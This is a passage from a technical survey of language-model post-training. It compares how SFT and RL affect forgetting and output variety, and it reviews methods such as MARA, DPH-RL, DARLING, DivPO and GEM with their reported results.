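These results don't show whether RL or SFT causes more forgetting, because Harmon and colleagues grouped RL-trained and SFT-trained reasoning models together after finding that they behaved similarly. The RL-trained models varied widely in how much they forgot. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, whose training included GRPO, forgot a substantial amount in many categories, mainly because it followed prompts poorly and sometimes produced random multilingual text. Intellect-2, another RL model, forgot almost nothing, but it also gained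 so little in mathematics that RL had probably left it nearly unchanged.

Harmon and colleagues also tried to reverse forgetting by averaging a model's parameters with those of its earlier checkpoint. This made two of the three models they tested worse, even when the earlier checkpoint had only a small weight in the average. The third improved slightly overall but still showed moderate forgetting.

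### Current training recipes

Most published recipes now have three stages. RLHF Book, Nathan Lambert's online textbook, describes them as the successors to InstructGPT's design. SFT teaches the model conversation format and basic instruction following. Preference training, through RLHF or a simpler method such as DPO, then adjusts style and other qualities that are hard to specify. RL with verifiable rewards comes last and improves performance on tasks with checkable answers. *Olmo 3* follows this order and reports gains at each stage.

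The last stage, RL, is using more computation than it used to. Only about 5% of the total computation for DeepSeek-R1, which popularized verifiable rewards, went to training after pretraining. The RL stage of Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, a later version of the largest Olmo 3 model, ran for four weeks on 200 GPUs. Results from older models with a short RL stage may therefore understate what RL does to newer ones.

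Many developers have also dropped the KL penalty from this stage. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the previous Olmo generation, includes a KL coefficient in its settings for RL with verifiable rewards, but Olmo 3's RL has no penalty. A 2026 lecture for RLHF Book lists other examples. GLM-5's developers removed the penalty to speed up improvement during RL, and Moonshot AI's recipes for its Kimi models, from K2 to K3, use neither a penalty nor a reference model. Lambert's team tested the penalty on TMax, a model that operates a computer's command line. A small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the team set the KL coefficient, β, to zero.

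Verifiable rewards are harder to exploit than a learned reward model, which weakens one of the reasons for the penalty. But the penalty may still matter for variety and for abilities that the reward doesn't test. In the experiments by Lai and colleagues, it made little difference to the trained tasks but helped protect an ability outside them.

Developers have replaced the penalty with limits on a different kind of drift, between the version of the model that generated a response and the version being updated. The two can differ noticeably when a model uses tools over many turns, because parts of the response may come from an older checkpoint, and the software that generates text calculates slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model. In TMax, training became unstable when tasks took more than about ten turns and remained stable with fewer than five.

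PPO's clipping rule handles this drift with the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities, which is unreliable for rare tokens. For example, when a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.001, the ratio is 10, although the distribution has hardly changed. A drop from 0.9 to 0.7 gives a ratio of only 0.78 but moves a fifth of the total probability to other tokens. A newer method, DPPO (divergence proximal policy optimization), instead uses how much probability has shifted and ignores updates from tokens where the shift is too large. GLM-5 and Kimi use other rules for the same purpose. All these rules compare the model with a recent version of itself, so they keep training stable but do not keep the model near its starting point.

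## Trials of methods meant to keep variety

Released models differ in too many ways for a comparison to show which part of training removes variety, so several groups have changed one part at a time. If variety returns, the changed part probably contributed to its loss, provided nothing else changed with it.

### Supervised fine-tuning before RL

RL can only reinforce responses that a model sometimes produces, so a model that SFT has made very narrow should learn less from RL. Liu, Liu and colleagues tested this in *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) by training EvoLM-4B, a small research model, on mathematics solutions for either 2 or 32 epochs. The longer training cut the entropy of its next-token predictions from 0.184 to 0.024. Both versions then received the same GRPO training.

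They also tried to repair the overtrained model before RL by averaging its parameters with the base model's, then resetting the few neurons that contributed most to its overconfident predictions. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on five mathematics benchmarks and three multiple-choice tests in other subjects.

| Test | Stage | 2 epochs | 32 epochs | 32 epochs, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
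| Mathematics | before RL | 10.8 | 11.8 | 8.1 |
| Mathematics | after RL | 20.0 | 17.5 | 19.7 |
| Other subjects | before RL | 7.4 | 8.3 | 2.8 |
| Other subjects | after RL | 14.1 | 12.2 | 15.3 |

The overtrained model was slightly more accurate than the 2-epoch model before RL and less accurate afterwards. The repaired model started worst and ended close to the 2-epoch model in mathematics, so accuracy after SFT is a poor predictor of how much RL will add. Most scores in other subjects are below chance, so they probably reflect whether the model gave a readable answer more than what it knew.

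The repair is good evidence that too much SFT holds RL back, but it doesn't show that low variety was the reason, because averaging the parameters also halved how far SFT had moved them. The effect was smaller on customer-service tasks with Qwen3-8B. After RL, the overtrained model averaged 45.1%, the moderately trained one 47.2%, and the repaired one 47.3%.

The choice of demonstrations can matter more than the length of training. In *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, Zhang, Wu and Li (2026) drew two equally large sets of correct solutions from one pool. A simple program labelled the steps in each solution, such as splitting a problem into cases, and recorded how often and in what order they occurred. By this measure, the solutions varied widely in one set and were similar in the other. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model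 on each set, then trained both copies with the same RL.

The problems came from 384 puzzle generators. SFT covered 63 of them, and both models then received the same RL on all 384. On the 321 generators that SFT had left out, the model fine-tuned on varied solutions still had a pass@8 16.9 points higher than the model fine-tuned on less varied ones. Across all the test problems, it solved 1,133 that the other model missed, while the other model solved 53 that it missed.

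These were single runs, and the comparison set was deliberately narrow, so 16.9 points probably overstates the gain over ordinary data selection. Zhang, Wu and Li also compared varied selection with random selection on three public collections of reasoning data. Varied selection gave better average accuracy and pass@8 after RL in every comparison.

The study also supports Karouzos and colleagues' advice to take demonstrations from many models. When Zhang, Wu and Li used twelve teacher models instead of one, with the same number of demonstrations, Qwen3-4B's pass@64 on unfamiliar puzzles after RL rose by about 18 points. Some of that gain could have come from better teachers rather than more variety. But selecting varied solutions also helped when a single model had written all of them, raising average pass@8 on ten mathematics benchmarks by 3.4 to 6.2 points.

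One possible reason is that GRPO learns from a prompt only when some attempts succeed and others fail. If a model solves a prompt with probability p, a group of eight attempts has mixed results with probability

$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8.$$

GRPO learns nothing from a prompt that a model always or never solves, so two models with the same average accuracy can give it different amounts to learn from. If both average 50%, a model that always solves half the prompts and never solves the rest gives GRPO nothing to learn from, while one that solves every prompt half the time gives mixed results on 99% of them. Before RL, the Olmo model trained on varied solutions had slightly lower average accuracy than the other model, but it had mixed results on 54.7% of 64 mathematics prompts, compared with 46.9%. This fits the explanation, but the difference is only five prompts.

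### A proof that the two stages conflict

Niu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training*, offer a proof that SFT and RL each undo part of the other's work, whichever comes first. For SFT followed by RL, they assume that the SFT model matches the distribution of demonstrations, p, exactly and that RL reaches its KL-penalised optimum. For a single prompt, the SFT loss then rises by

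$$\log Z - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[r(y)],$$

where Z is the same constant as in the formula for the optimum. This amount is the forward KL divergence from the demonstrations to the new policy, so it is never negative. It is zero when all the demonstrations earn the same reward.

SFT loss can rise even when the model has lost nothing useful. Suppose the demonstrations for the three-answer prompt follow the reference model's probabilities, so 36% of them give the wrong answer, C. At β = 0.1, RL raises the SFT loss by 3.2 nats just by eliminating C.

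The proof for RL followed by SFT assumes that SFT moves the model some distance from RL's optimum and that any such move lowers the reward. The proof depends mainly on the second assumption, which fails when several answers earn the same reward. SFT could then change a model that nearly always answers A into one that splits evenly between A and B without changing the reward.

Niu and colleagues tested SFT and GRPO in both orders on Qwen3-0.6B, using the task of judging whether English sentences were grammatical. When GRPO followed SFT, the SFT loss rose above that of the original model. When SFT followed GRPO, accuracy fell to 67.2%, below the original 69.5%. These results show that the stages can interfere with each other, but neither the theorems nor the tests measure variety.

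### A reward that evens out good answers

When all correct answers earn the same reward, the optimum of KL-penalised RL keeps the reference model's preferences among them. GX-Chen and colleagues designed MARA (mode anchored reward augmentation) to remove those preferences. It treats every response with a reward of at least some threshold as good, and picks as an anchor, z, the good response that the reference model finds most likely. Each good response y then earns

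$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta\,\bigl(\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\bigr),$$

while other responses keep their usual reward. The rarer a good response was in the reference model, the larger its bonus.

In the three-answer example, A is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1. B is 15 times rarer than A under the reference model, so at β = 0.1 its reward becomes 1 + 0.1 × log 15, or about 1.27. The extra 0.27 multiplies B's probability relative to A's by 15 at the optimum, which exactly cancels the reference model's preference for A. A and B each end up at 50%, and C has about 0.001%. Two sampled answers differ half the time, compared with 12% under the ordinary reward.

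The bonus also helps during training, when A tends to become increasingly common because the model samples it more often. B's reward after the KL penalty is higher than A's until the two are equally common, so B can recover.

Ordinary RL runs had collapsed when Qwen2.5-3B was asked to give 1 or 2 at random. On the same task, many of the MARA runs gave both numbers about equally often and were correct about as often as the ordinary runs. MARA worked with a KL penalty in either direction, and ordinary RL did worse with both. This supports the mathematical argument that the target matters more than the direction of the penalty.

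The results were weaker on open-ended questions. GX-Chen and colleagues used a learned reward model to train Qwen3-1.7B on users' conversations, then tested it on creative questions. The baseline algorithm, RLOO, which compares each response's reward with the average of the others, lowered the average number of distinct kinds of answer from 4.01 to 3.88. MARA raised it to 4.14 with the usual KL penalty and 4.62 with a forward one. Quality, as scored by a reward model not used in training, was 1.28 for RLOO, 1.45 for MARA with the usual penalty and 1.60 for MARA with the forward one. The standard errors on the number of kinds were about 0.25, so only the larger gain in variety is reasonably convincing. MARA did not improve embedding distance over RLOO.

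MARA may be less effective here because it evens out the probabilities of individual texts, not ideas, so an idea that the model can express in a hundred good ways still gets more probability than one it can express in ten. A drug design test showed a similar pattern. The model found 6,834 different high-scoring molecules with MARA and 6,569 without it, but a broader measure of structural variety did not improve.

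The reported results include no test of retention. MARA's even split between A and B is farther from the reference model than RL's usual optimum, so MARA could cause more forgetting if Shenfeld and colleagues are right that forgetting increases with distance from that model.

### A different divergence, or rehearsal

Other researchers have tried to preserve variety by changing the divergence in the penalty. *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) tested several divergences in DPO and found that reverse KL usually gave the best alignment but less varied outputs. In *The Choice of Divergence* (2025), Li, Zhou and colleagues applied the idea to RL with verifiable rewards. Their method, DPH-RL, first has the starting model attempt every training prompt eight times and separates the prompts the model nearly always solves from the rest.

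The model trains on the harder prompts with ordinary RL and no penalty. On the mastered prompts, it receives no reward and is trained only to stay close to the starting model, as measured on stored correct responses. One version measures this closeness with forward KL, and another uses Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained to write database queries in SQL. Bird is the benchmark that matches the training data, and Spider contains queries from other databases. The last column is the average over six mathematics tests, with several attempts per problem, after training only on SQL. All figures are percentages.

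| Method | Bird, one attempt | Bird, pass@8 | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4 | 68.8 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 66.2 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| RL with reverse KL | 60.0 | 69.8 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4 | 70.1 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| DPH-RL, JS | 62.8 | 70.5 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

The DPH-RL trial is one of the few to measure both variety and retention, and the method did well on both. It kept the model's mathematical ability almost unchanged, while the other methods lowered it by 8 to 12 points. The number of SQL problems the model could solve in 16 attempts still fell, but by less than with GRPO.

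Li, Zhou and colleagues blame reverse KL for much of the lost variety, but the Bird results don't support this well. Reverse KL gave a higher pass@8 than no penalty, and its pass@16 was about the same as forward KL's. DPH-RL's advantage was clearer on Spider and in mathematics, but it could come from the stored responses instead of the divergence. With forward KL, the method amounts to SFT on the model's own earlier responses, which is close to replay. The ordinary reverse-KL run didn't separate mastered prompts from the rest, so a run that applied reverse KL only to the mastered prompts would have been a fairer comparison.

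Further runs with the JS version suggest that this rehearsal matters. Rehearsing only the 8% of prompts that the model had solved in all eight attempts raised Spider pass@16 to 87.2%. Rehearsing a correct response for every prompt, while also training on every prompt with RL, raised it to 90.3% and brought Bird pass@16 to 76.6%, above the starting model's. But accuracy on a single attempt at Bird fell to 57.4%.

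The method also helped when the models trained on mathematics. Across seven benchmarks, again with several attempts per problem, Llama averaged 55.1% before training, 51.8% after GRPO and 54.2% with the JS version. The corresponding figures for Qwen2.5-Math-7B were 65.4%, 67.7% and 70.7%. All of these tasks have checkable answers, so the study does not show whether rehearsal keeps a model's stories or advice varied.

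### Rewarding different meanings

A more direct approach is to include variety in the reward. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, trained a classifier on human judgments of whether two responses mean essentially the same thing. Their method, DARLING, multiplies each response's quality score by the share of other responses in its group that differ from it in meaning.

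Suppose a model writes four jokes about programming, all with a quality score of 0.9, and two of them use the same pun on "bug". Each of those two differs from two of the other three jokes, so it gets a reward of 0.9 × 2/3, or 0.6. The other two get the full 0.9. The average is 0.75, so training makes the jokes with the repeated pun less likely and the other two more likely. A strange but bad joke would still get a low reward, because the reward is proportional to quality.

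Li, Zhang and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 prompts from real conversations. They compared DARLING with GRPO and with a version of GRPO that gives a higher reward to responses the model is unlikely to produce. They measured win rate on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, with GPT-4o as the judge. They measured variety on a separate test, as the average number of responses with different meanings.

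| Method | 8B win rate | 8B variety | 70B win rate | 70B variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.9% | 5.28 | 44.6% | 2.95 |
| GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 | 73.3% | 2.31 |
| GRPO, bonus for unlikely responses | 45.6% | 3.53 | 69.5% | 3.15 |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 | 80.4% | 4.26 |

GRPO removed more than half of the 8B model's variety, while DARLING preserved all of it and raised the win rate further. The bonus for unlikely responses restored less variety, which suggests that it matters whether the reward measures meaning or only the rarity of the text. DARLING may have raised the win rate further because a model that tries more kinds of response discovers better ones.

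The variety scores may be biased towards DARLING, since its classifier was trained on the same human judgments as the classifier used in the test. The win rates don't have this problem. DARLING also beat GRPO on creative writing and, with Qwen3 models of 4 and 14 billion parameters, had higher pass@1 and pass@k on competition mathematics. It is the only RL method here with clear gains on both open-ended and checkable tasks, though the main results don't include a test of retention.

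### Choosing preference pairs for variety

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced DivPO, which keeps the DPO loss and changes only the training pairs. Ordinary DPO usually pairs the highest-scoring response in a group with the lowest-scoring one. DivPO uses the most unusual of the high-scoring responses as the preferred response and the most typical of the low-scoring ones as the rejected response. A setting called ρ controls how far below the best score a response can fall and still count as high-scoring.

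In one test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to invent a person with a first name, a birthplace and a job. Any correctly formatted answer earned a reward of 1. The original model named more than 10% of its characters Astrid. The table shows the number of different names, cities and jobs, each as a share of all valid answers, averaged over the three. "Online" means the model kept generating new responses during training.

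| Method | Variety | Valid answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.1% | 45.5% |
| DPO | 20.4% | 99.3% |
| Online DPO | 8.5% | 99.99% |
| DivPO | 45.0% | 98.7% |
| Online DivPO | 54.1% | 99.8% |

Scores from a separate reward model were almost the same for all five. The fall under DPO is partly an effect of sample size, because the share of different names tends to fall as a sample grows and the original model gave fewer than half as many valid answers as the DPO model. The two DPO runs can be compared with each other, and the online version produced a much narrower range of names. Every valid character earned the same reward, so the model had no incentive to favour some names over others.

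On-policy responses protected older abilities in many of the experiments on forgetting, but here they made the loss of variety worse, because the training data narrows as the model's responses do. With DivPO, however, the online version produced more varied responses, probably because the preferred pairs change as once-rare names become common. The effect of fresh samples on variety therefore depends on which samples the training favours.

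In a more open-ended task, the model had to suggest five words for a story with a given title. With ρ at 30%, DivPO's suggestions were 74.6% more varied than DPO's, but their average quality score was 6.4% lower. They were 13.6% more varied than the untrained model's suggestions and scored 39.6% higher. When the original Llama model turned the suggestions into full stories, DivPO's gain in variety over DPO shrank. Each set of sixteen stories contained an average of 814 different words with DivPO's suggestions and 708 with DPO's, and the DivPO stories scored about 2% lower for quality.

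Li, Zhang and colleagues included DivPO in their comparison on general instructions. With DivPO, the 8B model averaged 4.34 different responses, more than twice GRPO's 2.08 but fewer than the 5.28 it averaged before training. Its win rate was 43.5%, about five points below GRPO's. Lanchantin and colleagues report no retention results for these writing tasks.

### A gentler supervised loss

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, changed the SFT loss itself. Ordinary SFT raises the score, or logit, of the demonstrated token and lowers the score of every other token in proportion to its probability. If the demonstration says "I like coffee", this includes lowering "tea", which would also have been a sensible continuation. Their method, GEM, lowers the other tokens in proportion to a sharper distribution,

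$$q_j = \frac{f_j^{1/T}}{\sum_k f_k^{1/T}},$$

where f_j is the model's current probability for token j. Setting T to 1 gives ordinary SFT, and the main experiments used 0.7. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the third is the demonstrated one. Ordinary SFT lowers the fourth token's score by 0.1 times the learning rate, and GEM lowers it by 0.06 times the learning rate. GEM lowers the most likely wrong token by slightly more than SFT does, so it protects rare alternatives by concentrating on the model's main competing prediction.

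GEM also has a flatter target than ordinary SFT. If demonstrations use one token 90% of the time and another 10%, SFT trains the model toward those proportions, while GEM trains it toward about 82% and 18%. If only one token ever appears, both methods train the model toward giving it a probability of 1, but GEM's updates shrink faster as the model approaches that point. When the demonstrated token has reached 95% and there is one alternative, GEM's update is about 0.3 times as strong as SFT's.

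They fine-tuned the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B for three epochs on UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts with responses from other language models.

| Measure | SFT | GEM |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the model's predictions | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Chat win rate, one response | 24.5% | 24.9% |
| HumanEval, one attempt | 32.7% | 32.6% |
| HumanEval, pass@100 | 75.5% | 82.5% |
| Average drop on six older benchmarks | 1.5 points | 0.3 points |

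GEM increased variety with little apparent loss in the quality of single responses. When a reward model chose the best of 32 chat responses, GEM's win rate was 3.1 points higher than SFT's. Two common remedies for overfitting, weight decay and adding noise to the model's inputs, left the entropy almost unchanged. The trial covered open-ended chat, programming tasks with checkable answers, and retention.

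The reason GEM reduced forgetting is less clear. Li, Chen and colleagues argue that when training keeps alternative responses probable, the model has to retain the knowledge behind them. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) instead describes reduced forgetting as leading to more varied outputs. GEM also changed the parameters less than ordinary SFT did at the same learning rate, and Joshi and colleagues showed that smaller updates can prevent much of SFT's forgetting without any change to the loss. Comparing GEM with ordinary SFT at several lower learning rates would show how much of GEM's benefit comes from smaller updates and how much from keeping alternative responses probable.
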